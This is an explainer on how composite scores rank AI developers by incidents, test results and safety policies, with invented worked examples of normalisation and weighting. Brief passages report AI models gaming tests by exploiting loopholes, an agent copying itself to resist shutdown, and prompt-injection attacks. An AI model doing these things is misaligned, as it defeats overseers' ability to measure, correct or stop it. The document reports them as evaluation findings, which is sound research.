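# Composite scores of AI incidents and capability risk across developers

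## What a composite score of developers is and what it assumes

A composite score of AI developers is a single number or letter grade that combines different kinds of measurements of each company, such as counts of reported incidents, lawsuits, test results for hazardous capabilities, and published safety policies. Universities and non-profit organisations publish these scores so that policymakers, buyers and the public can compare developers.

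In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies and gave Anthropic a B+ and xAI a D for information sharing. These grades measure openness. The panel's evidence included whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), whether it signed several voluntary codes, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. None of the ten indicators under that heading counts people harmed, so the grades don't show whether xAI's models do more harm than Anthropic's.

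### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They wrote it for indices of countries, but the terms also apply to companies.

- An *indicator* is one measured quantity that enters the score, for example the number of lawsuits alleging harm from a developer's chatbot.
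- *Normalisation* converts indicators with different units to a common scale. Twelve lawsuits and a 70% refusal rate on harmful requests might both become numbers between 0 and 100.
- A *weight* sets how much an indicator counts. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a privacy scorecard of five AI coding assistants, uses weights that experts chose for three categories of privacy practice.
- *Aggregation* is the rule that turns the weighted values into one number, such as an average over four test results.
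- *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm to occur. For a chatbot it might be conversations, for a driverless car miles driven.
- An *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure: 20 incidents in 10 million conversations is a rate of 2 per million.

The difference between a count and a rate causes more trouble than anything else on the list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. If people used AI systems twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about a fifth, assuming the database caught the same share of them in both years. Similarly, within a single year, the developer with the most users will tend to have the most incidents even if its product is safer. The OECD and JRC say that a fair comparison of small and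 large countries requires dividing by a suitable measure of size, such as population.

### Three objects of measurement

People use developer scores to measure three different things: harm that has happened, harm that a model could do, and how a company manages risk.

Incident reports and court cases have the great advantage of being evidence of actual injuries and losses. But they lag behind the technology, because a report filed this year may concern a model that the developer has since withdrawn. Their number also depends on how many people used the product and on whether anyone noticed and recorded the event.

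Tests measure what a model could do. Some probe hazardous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and others probe the safeguards meant to stop users from drawing on those abilities. The company Gray Swan, for example, runs 17 benchmarks on leading models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often an attacker can take over a model with instructions hidden in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A model can fail such a test without anyone being hurt, and a model that fails badly may cause little harm if few people deploy it.

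Risk management shows up in documents and procedures, such as a published safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or an agreement with outside testers, which are inputs to safety. The OECD and JRC complain that builders of composite scores too often mix inputs with outputs. Their example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. They argue that an index of innovation performance should include only the number of new products, or that number per unit of spending. An AI score that adds the size of a company's safety team to its record of incidents has the same defect.

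Combining measures is most misleading when the same event counts for a developer in one and against it in another. A developer might discover that its model leaked private data, publish an account of the failure and explain the repair. In a count of incidents, this counts against the company. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani), an index of how openly AI producers are governed and how far outsiders can influence them, does not penalise disclosed incidents and treats them as evidence of accountability when a technical account accompanies them. Either treatment is reasonable for its own purpose, but averaging them partly cancels the incident out, so the result describes neither the harm nor the company's openness about it.

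A composite score needs a stated purpose because its users need different information. An insurer setting a premium wants the rate of past losses, and a whistleblowing policy matters to it mainly as a predictor of losses. A regulator deciding which unreleased model to inspect first has no incident record for those models and must rely on tests. A hospital choosing a supplier may care most about how quickly the company responds to problems. Each would choose different indicators and weights, and would be right to ignore a ranking built for one of the others.

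### The steps of construction

The OECD and JRC list ten steps for building a composite score. First, the builder sets out a framework that defines what the score should measure and divides it into parts, based on what would be desirable to measure rather than on what data exist. Second, the builder selects data, checking each indicator for relevance and quality, and may use a proxy when the figure they want is unavailable. For example, the number of monthly visitors to a chatbot's website might stand in for an unpublished count of conversations, but only after some check that the two are correlated.

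The next step is handling missing data, which may be the hardest part of scoring AI developers. A builder can drop incomplete cases or fill the gaps with estimates. Most methods of filling gaps assume that the gaps are random or that other recorded facts explain them. That assumption fails when the value itself is the reason it is missing, as when high-income households decline to report their income. A developer that withholds a bad test result creates the same kind of gap, and the OECD and JRC note that no statistical test can identify gaps of this kind.

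Mushkani handles missing evidence by calculating the score three ways. For example, if five of ten indicators have evidence and average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 0.30 when unknowns count as 0, 0.60 when they are left out, and 0.80 when they count as 1. The difference between the lowest and highest scores equals the share of indicators without evidence. In the pilot results, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20 with unknowns left out, but evidence existed for only about 40% of OpenAI's indicators and 28% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's range is therefore about 0.60 wide, five times the gap between the two companies, so their order could easily depend on information that neither has published.

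After filling gaps in the data, the builder studies how the indicators relate to one another, since two that always move together amount to one indicator with double weight. The OECD and JRC warn against doing this formally when there are few cases relative to indicators. Developer indices nearly always have this problem. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades nine companies on 37 indicators.

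Normalisation puts the indicators on a common scale, where one extreme value can become an unintended benchmark for every other developer. Weighting and aggregation then produce the score. Both should follow the framework, and the builder should decide openly whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In the sensitivity analysis, the builder recalculates the score under other defensible choices (different weights, one indicator removed, another method for missing values) and reports how far the ranks move. The remaining steps are tracing the results back to the indicators, comparing them with other measures, and presenting them.

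Following the sequence produces a record of choices that outsiders can dispute. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) provides such a record for a ranking of countries, with separate accounts of imputation, outliers, normalisation and robustness. Following the sequence does not make a score correct, however. The OECD and JRC concede that building an index depends more on the modeller's craft than on accepted scientific rules, and they say an index is justified by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers.

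### Averages and compensation

Most composites use one of two averages. The arithmetic mean adds the values and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a developer scores 90 for its published policies and 10 for its safeguards:

- arithmetic mean: (90 + 10) / 2 = 50
- geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30

A second developer with 50 on both indicators scores 50 under either mean. The arithmetic mean gives the first developer the same score because its excellent policies offset its poor safeguards, which is called compensation. The geometric mean allows less compensation and gives the first developer only 30. Ten more points on either indicator would raise the first developer's arithmetic mean from 50 to 55. Its geometric mean would rise to only 31.6 if policies went from 90 to 100, but to 42.4 if safeguards went from 10 to 20, so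 the geometric mean gives a company that wants a better score a reason to improve its weakest area first.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems, so a zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. Under an equal-weight arithmetic mean, Zhipu AI's model GLM-5 received 63 out of 100 in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) despite a zero on one of its four dimensions. Neither result is obviously right. The grade of "fair" conceals a total failure, but a geometric mean of zero would erase three respectable results because of one test. That would be especially unfair if the zero reflected missing evidence, as it does in the lowest of Mushkani's three scores.

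The geometric mean still permits some compensation, since scores of 90 and 10 give the same result as 30 and 30. A builder who wants no compensation for a given indicator can set a minimum score for it. Mushkani recommends minimums for each part of the index when buyers use it for safety-critical purchases. A builder can also subtract a penalty from the final score, as Adeleke and colleagues do for countries whose governments they find using AI systems that they class as an unacceptable risk.

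Weights can matter even more than the choice of average, because they can change which object the score measures. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a model's safety score *s* with its general capability *c* by the formula

score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

and lets the user choose *w*. At *w* = 0 the result reflects only how the model behaved in safety tests. At *w* = 1 it reflects only how weak the model is, on the reasoning that a less capable system is less dangerous. Take two invented models, one with a safety score of 80 and capability of 60, the other with 60 and 20. At *w* = 0 the more capable model leads by 80 to 60. At *w* = 0.5 it trails by 57 to 69. The order flips at a weight of about 0.29, and nothing in the test data could tell a user which side of that line to stand on. It depends on whether the user is asking about behaviour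 or about potential for harm.

### The dispute over aggregation

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single score. The OECD and JRC quote Sharpe's 2004 description of two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary number can capture something real, and that it attracts the attention of the media and so of policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

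For AI developers, the aggregators' case is mostly about incentives. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades create reputational pressure toward safety. Grades do spread easily in news coverage. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the top mark in its headline, though it cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reporting on the same index, led with the weakening of earlier commitments, which can be reported without a composite score, and gave the grades and ranks afterwards.

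It is easier to show that a public score gets attention than that it leads developers to improve. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Companies may have responded to the public score at first and the effect may then have worn off, but the averages don't settle this because the 2025 edition also added indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

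Those who oppose combining indicators into a single score have the stronger technical argument about weights. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how economically organisations use AI models, acknowledges that there is no principled basis for fixing weights in advance across competing goals. It uses equal weights as a baseline, then applies a method called "benefit of the doubt", which finds the weights most favourable to each organisation, provided that no organisation would score above 1 under those same weights. This addresses the complaint that a particular company scored badly because the weights were chosen against it. But without further limits on the weights, any organisation that is best on a single indicator can get a perfect score, and each organisation's score reflects a different idea of what matters.

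Reporting each measure separately avoids having to choose weights and keeps detail that an average would lose. In the Gray Swan results that iAfrica reported test by test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 62.8% of cases. A single score for Google would have hidden both results. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", which suggests that comparison can create pressure without a composite. The drawback is that readers who must choose one supplier from a table of 17 columns will weigh the columns somehow, probably without writing the weights down.

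The dispute matters more for some pairs of developers than for others. A developer that is better on every indicator ranks higher with any positive weights and either kind of average. Anthropic's grades are higher than xAI's in all six areas that the Future of Life Institute covers, so reweighting those areas could not put xAI ahead. When one developer has stronger safeguards and the other has a cleaner incident record, their order depends on the weights.

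## Putting unlike counts on one scale: a worked example

The builder of a composite score can only weight indicators that share a scale, and the choice of scale can change a ranking as much as the weights do. The five developers in this table are invented, and a higher incident count or test score always means more risk.

| Developer | Incidents | Weekly users (millions) | Hazardous-capability test (0–100) |
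|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1,000 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 30 |

Developer A is an outlier, with six times as many incidents as B. It also has the most users, which affects its incident rate, but the methods below use raw counts.

### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 1, and places the rest in proportion:

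(count − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

B's score is (20 − 2) / (120 − 2) = 0.15. The five scores are 1, 0.15, 0.07, 0.02 and 0, so A's high count puts the other four developers in the bottom sixth of the scale. B has ten times as many incidents as E, but someone who saw only the scores would think the two were nearly equal.

The same thing happens with real data. *Step 4 Normalisation*, a set of JRC training slides (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), applies min-max to the long-term unemployment rates of 27 countries. The average rate was 2.15%, but one country had 7.7%. With the scale reversed so that low unemployment scored high, the average score was 0.77. The distribution was exactly as lopsided as before, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another moves and stretches a set of values but doesn't change its shape.

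Min-max scores also depend on which other developers are in the index. If A withdrew, B would have the highest count, and its score would rise from 0.15 to 1 with no new incidents.

### Z-scores

A z-score is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations:

(count − mean) / standard deviation

The mean of the five counts is 31.2 and their standard deviation is 44.8. The z-scores are 1.98 for A, −0.25 for B, −0.47 for C, −0.61 for D and −0.65 for E. Z-scoring is also a linear method, so the four developers with lower counts are still bunched together.

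Analysts often use z-scores to detect outliers, flagging any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. With five developers, this rule can never flag anything. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if A's deviation is *d*, the other four add up to −*d*, and their squares add up to at least *d*²/4. The variance is the average of all five squares, so it is at least (*d*² + *d*²/4) / 5 = *d*²/4. The standard deviation is then at least *d*/2, and A's z-score is at most 2. If A had 1,200 incidents instead of 120, its z-score would rise only from 1.98 to 2.00, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

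The highest possible z-score among *n* developers is √(*n* − 1), so an index needs at least eleven developers before any of them can exceed 3. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index could score above 2.83. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, lowers the limit for five developers from 2 to 1.79.

Other outlier rules have similar trouble. Adeleke and colleagues, whose Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries, treat an indicator for outliers when its skewness (lopsidedness) is above 2 and its kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) is above 3.5. None of the 15 indicators they tested met those conditions. For five values, the population formula for skewness cannot give more than 1.5, however extreme the largest value, but the small-sample formula in common spreadsheet programs gives 2.13 for the invented incident counts.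 With five developers, a rule that works for 135 countries may therefore flag an indicator or not depending on which formula the software uses.

### Logarithms and caps

Taking logarithms before scaling reduces the influence of a very large count. Builders usually take log(1 + count), since the logarithm of zero is undefined. With natural logarithms, A becomes 4.796, B 3.045 and E 1.099, so B's min-max score is (3.045 − 1.099) / (4.796 − 1.099) = 0.53. The scores for A to E are 1, 0.53, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.

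The scores now show differences among the smaller developers, but incidents no longer count equally. The two incidents that separate D from E change the score by 0.14, while the last two of A's 120 change it by 0.005, about thirty times less. This unequal weighting is hard to defend if each incident is an injured person, but easier if the builder thinks that large counts partly reflect publicity and so trusts only their rough order of magnitude.

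A blunter method is to cap A's count at the second-highest value, 20, and then apply min-max, which gives 1, 1, 0.44, 0.11 and 0. A and B now score the same because the cap removes 100 of A's incidents. This makes sense if those 100 turn out to be repeat reports of one event, but if they are real and separate, the score no longer shows the most important fact in the table, which is that A had 100 more incidents than B.

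### Fixed reference values

The methods so far take their end points from the developers being compared. A builder can instead measure each count against a reference value. Mushkani does this in the AI Pluralism Index for counts such as the number of languages a product supports or the number of public consultations. There a higher count earns credit, but the same formula works for incidents, where a higher count means more risk:

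score = log(1 + count) / log(1 + reference), with a maximum of 1

Mushkani sets the reference at the 95th percentile of the counts in a release and freezes it for that version of the index. With the usual interpolation, the 95th percentile of the five incident counts is 100, four-fifths of the way from B's count to A's. A through E then score 1, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.24. E no longer scores 0 just for having the fewest incidents of the five, as it did under min-max, because a score of 0 now means no incidents.

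Suppose A's count doubles to 240 in next year's edition and the other counts stay the same. Under min-max, B's score falls from 0.15 to 0.08, as if B had become safer. With the reference frozen at 100, B's score stays at 0.66. If the builder recalculated the 95th percentile for the new edition, however, the reference would rise to 196 and B's score would fall to 0.58. Mushkani presents the scores as comparable across releases because the reference is frozen per version, but they are comparable only if the next version keeps the old value.

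A frozen reference has a drawback too, because A scores 1 in both years even though its incidents doubled. A higher reference would leave more room at the top but would lower the other developers' scores.

Some index builders use reference points from outside the data. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses two anchors for each ability, by default a strong existing system at the bottom and a target such as expert-team performance at the top, and clips values beyond them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* maps its final scores to absolute grading bands, so a rival's improvement doesn't change a model's grade. In one index, Adeleke and colleagues score a country's AI policies against the theoretical range of their scoring sheet, 0 to 22, but apply ordinary min-max scaling to the 15 indicators they take from other organisations. Incident counts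 have no obvious upper anchor because there is no agreed worst possible number of incidents.

### What the choice does to a ranking

| Developer | Count | Min-max | Z-score | Min-max of log(1 + count) | Capped, then min-max | Log against reference of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 | 1.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.66 |
| C | 10 | 0.07 | −0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
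| D | 4 | 0.02 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| E | 2 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Every column keeps the order of the counts, apart from the tie that the cap creates, but the choice of method can change the ranking once the builder adds a second indicator. Min-max turns the hazardous-capability scores into 0.6, 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. When the builder averages these with the incident scores at equal weight, A gets 0.80 under all four 0-to-1 methods for scaling incidents. B gets 0.58 with plain min-max, 0.76 with logarithms, 0.83 with the fixed reference and 1.00 with the cap. With the same data and weights, A therefore ranks as the riskiest developer under plain min-max and logarithms, and B does under the fixed reference and the cap.

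This happens because each method determines how much one indicator counts relative to the other. Under plain min-max, an extra incident adds 1/118 to a developer's incident score and an extra point on the hazard test adds 1/50 to its test score, so one incident counts as much as 0.42 test points. Under the cap, each incident up to the 20th counts as much as 2.8 test points, and further incidents add nothing. Hardly anyone who builds an index chooses these relative weights deliberately. Domínguez-Torreiro makes the related point that equal gaps between numbers on an ordinal scale need not reflect equal differences in the world.

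How much this matters depends on the data. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated their country index with seven normalisation methods and found that the choice of method moved ranks relatively little as long as they used arithmetic averages. Changing the weights or switching to geometric averages moved ranks more. But their index covered 135 countries, and none of its indicators met their outlier rule. Incident counts for a handful of AI companies are likely to look much more like the invented table.

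### Min-max in a published risk report

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) combines benchmark scores for 18 models. It first uses min-max scaling to place each score between the lowest and highest results on that benchmark among the models tested. General benchmarks, such as coding and mathematics, get half the weight, and benchmarks specific to a risk area, such as knowledge of cybersecurity, get the other half. Within each half, every benchmark counts equally.

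The result is a capability score, even though it appears in a risk report. For risk, the lab uses fixed thresholds, which it calls yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (intolerable outcomes), to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Using a relative score for capability and fixed thresholds for risk seems right, because it is meaningful to compare a model's ability with its rivals', but a model shouldn't move into a safer zone because somebody released a more dangerous one.

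In the lab's published results, the models range from 73.0 to 92.2 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and from 6.7 to 86.7 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Min-max stretches both ranges to the same length, so a percentage point on IFEval counts about four times as much as a point on AIME. A model's scaled score also depends on the weakest model in the set. On HumanEval, a test of basic programming, GPT-4o's 93.9 becomes 0.84, but it would become 0.78 without Meta's smallest model, Llama-3.1-8b.

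A later version of the report appears to have dropped this score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), organises its results by risk area. It has no chapter on general capability, which contained the formula in the earlier version, and its change log lists no replacement.

### Zeros, gaps and double counts

Zero counts cause trouble because a zero often becomes the bottom of the scale. If E had no incidents instead of two, D's score under min-max of log(1 + count) would rise from 0.14 to 0.34, even though D's count stayed at four. The score also depends on the constant inside the logarithm. With E at zero, adding 0.01 instead of 1 would give D a score of 0.64, closer to A's score than to E's.

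In their robustness tests, Adeleke and colleagues add 50 to each score before taking the geometric mean, then subtract 50 from the result, so that a single zero doesn't make the composite zero. With equal weights, scores of 90 and 0 produce a composite of 34, compared with 45 under the arithmetic mean. Adding a number other than 50 would change the composite.

Missing data can become zeros by accident or by choice, as in the lowest of Mushkani's three scores. Entering zero penalises developers for withholding results when a higher score is better, but rewards them when a higher score means more risk. Suppose B withholds its hazardous-capability result, the worst of the five, and the builder enters 0. B's composite under plain min-max falls from 0.58 to 0.08, which moves it from second-riskiest developer to safest. The false zero also changes the scale for the other developers, so E's composite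 rises from 0 to 0.21.

Leaving the gap blank also assumes a value for it. Adeleke and colleagues point out that averaging a country's remaining indicators is the same as filling the gap with that average. They prefer to fill it with the mean of countries in the same region and income group. Using this mean instead of zero moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by ten places or more. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 outside indicators and Antigua and Barbuda lacked 5, and the audit of the index could not rule out that the method of filling gaps had influenced their ranks.

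With five developers, the peer group is very small. The other four have an average hazard score of 50, thirty points below B's real result. The OECD and JRC recommend filling a gap several times with different plausible values, since a single estimate makes the result look more certain than it is. For B, this would produce a wide range.

Double counting happens when two indicators record the same events. If the builder adds lawsuits as a third indicator, and half of each developer's incidents led to one, the lawsuit counts are 60, 10, 5, 2 and 1. After min-max scaling, these are identical to the incident scores. Each indicator has a weight of one-third, so incidents now make up two-thirds of the composite and the hazard test one-third. A's lead over B grows from 0.22 to 0.43.

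Stages of one process can overlap in the same way. Liu and colleagues test whether an AI agent will copy itself when an automated process keeps shutting down its service. They report four milestones separately: noticing the shutdowns, deciding to counteract them, launching a new copy, and setting up a separate deployment that survives. An agent that reaches the last milestone has also passed the earlier ones, so an average of all four would count a single successful run four times. Mistral-small-3.1-24b launched copies in 100% of runs, so it would average 75% even though it never completed the last step.

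Correlation between indicators can suggest double counting but doesn't prove it. Lawsuits and incidents might be correlated because both reflect a dangerous product, even if every lawsuit concerned an event not already counted as an incident. With only five developers, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Matching the records event by event is a surer check. If they overlap, the builder can count each event once or let the overlapping indicators share one weight. Builders don't always adjust for a high correlation. Adeleke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between their indicator for fairness and non-discrimination and the broader score it feeds into, and their audit describes the indicator as somewhat redundant. They considered lowering its weight but kept it equal for simplicity and ease of communication.

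### Equal weights, unequal influence

The weight a builder assigns to an indicator is its nominal weight. The indicator's actual influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary between developers. An indicator on which every developer scores the same can't affect the order, even with 90% of the weight.

Suppose the builder applies min-max scaling to incidents but divides the hazard scores by 100, since they already have a natural range. Incident scores then run from 0 to 1, and hazard scores only from 0.3 to 0.8. With equal nominal weights, differences in incidents can move two developers up to 0.50 apart in the composite, while differences in hazard scores can move them up to 0.25 apart. If the variation the two indicators share is split equally between them, incidents account for about three-quarters of the composite's variance. To give the two equal influence, the builder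 would have to weight incidents at about one-third and the hazard test at about two-thirds.

Using min-max scaling on both indicators reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two indicators with the same range can still differ in spread. In Domínguez-Torreiro's example, both indicators ran from 0 to 1 after min-max scaling, but the employment rate had a variance of 0.08 and the long-term unemployment rate 0.05. Z-scores give every indicator the same variance, which can also be a mistake. Small variation sometimes means that developers really are alike, and then the indicator should have little influence. If five developers scored 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 on the hazard test, z-scores would stretch these trivial differences until they mattered as much as the difference between 2 and 120 incidents.

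Removing indicators one at a time shows how much each one affects the ranking. In the Global Index, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources has a nominal weight of only 3% (half of a 30% pillar in one of five equal dimensions), compared with 4% for AI literacy policy. Yet removing the low-carbon indicator shifted countries by a combined 34 places, more than removing any other. One likely reason is that it carries information the rest of the index lacks. Its correlation with rule of law, the only other indicator in its pillar, is 0.14.

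### A penalty outside the average

The Global Index penalizes governments that use unacceptable-risk AI systems, and it keeps this penalty out of the average so that good results can't simply cancel it. Adeleke and colleagues calculate a country's score from all the other indicators, then multiply it by 0.96 for one documented system, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries.

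The multiplier applies whatever a country's other results are, so a country with one such system can't score above 96. But a country with a raw score of 80, which the penalty reduces to 76.8, can get back to 80 by raising its raw score to 83.3. Adeleke and colleagues are therefore right to say in their technical annex that strong performance doesn't *fully* offset misuse. A builder who wanted a stricter rule could cap the score, for example at 70 for any developer with a confirmed case of a certain kind.

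Where the penalty is applied matters more than its size. The same index multiplies a policy framework's score by 0.9 if the framework exempts defence and security. This is a larger cut than multiplying by 0.96, but it applies only within a single indicator. For AI literacy, which has 4% of the weight, it lowers a country's total score by at most about 0.3 points out of 100.

If this design were applied to AI developers, multiplying a risk score by 0.96 would lower the penalised developer's risk, so the builder must first convert risk into safety by subtracting it from 1. Under plain min-max, D's composite risk of 0.11 becomes a safety score of 0.89. One penalty cuts that to 0.86 and raises D's risk to 0.14. The same penalty raises A's risk only from 0.80 to 0.81, because it removes 4% of a safety score of just 0.20. A fixed deduction would raise both risks by the same amount. Either version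 counts only documented cases, so it favours developers whose failures nobody has documented.

A builder can also apply this idea within a single test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* tests a model on each item under several conditions, then takes either the mean or the worst score for that item. If a model scores 100 under four conditions and 0 under the fifth, the mean is 80 and the worst score is 0. The pipeline then averages the worst scores across items, so a model can still offset a total failure on one item with good behaviour on the others.

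## Scores from ranks and scores from rates

Dividing each developer's incidents by its users changes how the developers compare more than any of the scaling methods did. Per million weekly users, A had 0.12 incidents, B 0.05, C 0.10, D 0.20 and E 0.40. E had the highest rate even though it had the fewest incidents, and B had the lowest rate even though its count was the second highest.

Both orders are useful. If each incident injured one person, A's product injured 120 people and E's injured two, so an agency trying to prevent as many injuries as possible might reasonably start with A. Someone choosing a product should care more about the rate. Weekly users are a crude measure of exposure, since one person may send a single message and another hundreds, but they are good enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

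### Four composites from the same data

A rank-based score keeps only each developer's place in the order. With five developers, the lowest value on an indicator gets 0, the next 0.25, and so on up to 1 for the highest. Each developer's score is the share of the other developers with lower values.

The table shows four versions of the composite score, each giving equal weight to incidents and the hazardous-capability test. The first and third columns use min-max scaling for both indicators, and the second and fourth use ranks for both. A higher score still means more risk.

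| Developer | Min-max of counts | Ranks of counts | Min-max of rates | Ranks of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is the riskiest developer under min-max scaling of counts. Under ranks of counts, B is the riskiest, because A's lead of 100 incidents is worth one place, while B's lead of 20 points on the test is worth two, since C's test score lies between theirs.

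B and E tie for first place under min-max scaling of rates. B has the worst test score and the best incident rate, and E has the reverse. The two measures fully offset each other, so both developers score 0.50. Someone who saw only the composite would think they posed similar risks.

All five developers tie when the composite score combines their ranks by incident rate and by test score at equal weight. The order by rate is E, D, A, C, B, and the order by test score is the exact reverse, so every developer's two rank scores add up to 1. The two indicators put every pair of developers in opposite orders, and equally weighted ranks can't show which developer in a pair is riskier. The tie is therefore not evidence that the developers are equally risky.

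### One extreme value

Suppose A's count rises from 120 to 1,200 and nothing else changes. A's rate becomes 1.2 per million, the highest of the five.

| Developer | Min-max of counts | Ranks of counts | Min-max of rates | Ranks of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.375 |
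| E | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The biggest change is in the third column, where E falls from joint first to last. E still has two incidents among five million users, but its rate was at the top of the scale and is now less than a third of the way up.

A already had the most incidents, so the ranks of counts don't change. In the ranks of rates, A goes from third place to first and pushes D and E down a place each, which breaks the tie. The effect is limited because one developer's change can move any other developer by at most one place on an indicator. If A's count rose again, to 12,000, neither rank-based column would change, but E's score under min-max of rates would fall to 0.01.

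Research on AI benchmarks supports the idea that ranks are harder to distort. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to include in the model's training data for it to come top, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it.

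They compared the arithmetic mean with the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. The rank scores in the tables above are mean win rates in which the higher risk counts as the win. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed training on 13 tasks to top the leaderboard under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5 subjects for a leaderboard of 22 models.

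The likely reason is that under an arithmetic mean, a model that goes from 30% to 100% on one task gains 70 points, which can compensate for small deficits on many others. Under the mean win rate, the most it can gain from a task is first place.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. This difficulty gives little protection to a composite with two or three indicators, because a developer could try every combination.

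### What ranks discard

Ranks limit the effect of extreme values because they ignore the size of the differences between developers, but that size often matters. A's 100 extra incidents over B count the same as D's two extra incidents over E. A could cut its incidents from 120 to 21 without improving its rank-based score, while D could move below E by getting three reports removed. If developers care about their scores, D has a reason to dispute a few database entries, but A has no reason to make its product safer.

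Ranking also turns trivial differences in score into full places. If A scored 69.9 on the hazard test, it would still be behind C, which scored 70, and would still trail B in the composite. At 70.1, it would pass C and tie with B. Tests of this kind are not precise enough for a 0.2-point difference to be meaningful.

The *CORTEX* framework (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It scores 29 kinds of AI failure, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data, using the AI Incident Database. It converts the number of incidents of each kind into a likelihood from 0 to 5 according to its percentile rank, and combines this with an impact score and several adjustments for context. Cultural bias from training data, with 24 incidents, gets a likelihood of 3, while deepfake abuse, with 25, gets 4. Prompt injection, with 42 incidents, and toxic or misleading output, with 66,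 both get 5. They also have the same impact score, so both have a composite score of 0.756.

The scoring doesn't consistently follow the ranks either. Muhammad and colleagues state that the top quarter by frequency scores 5, which would be about seven of the 29 kinds, but only three score 5. Of the three kinds with 12 incidents each, one gets a likelihood of 2 and the other two get 1. Two kinds get a likelihood of 0 despite having two and three recorded incidents. The counts add up to 624, about half of the more than 1,200 incidents that the framework is supposed to classify.

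More fundamentally, the percentile rank of a count is not a likelihood, and CORTEX doesn't divide by exposure or adjust for how often each kind of failure gets reported. CORTEX compares kinds of failure, not developers, but anyone who applied its method to developers would be using the second column of the tables above.

### Dependence on who is listed

The list of developers affects a ranking, which is easier to see if each place is worth one point, from 0 for the lowest of the five to 4 for the highest. On counts and test scores together, B has 3 + 4 = 7 points and A has 4 + 2 = 6. If C leaves the index, the scale runs from 0 to 3, and B (2 + 3) and A (3 + 2) tie at 5 points.

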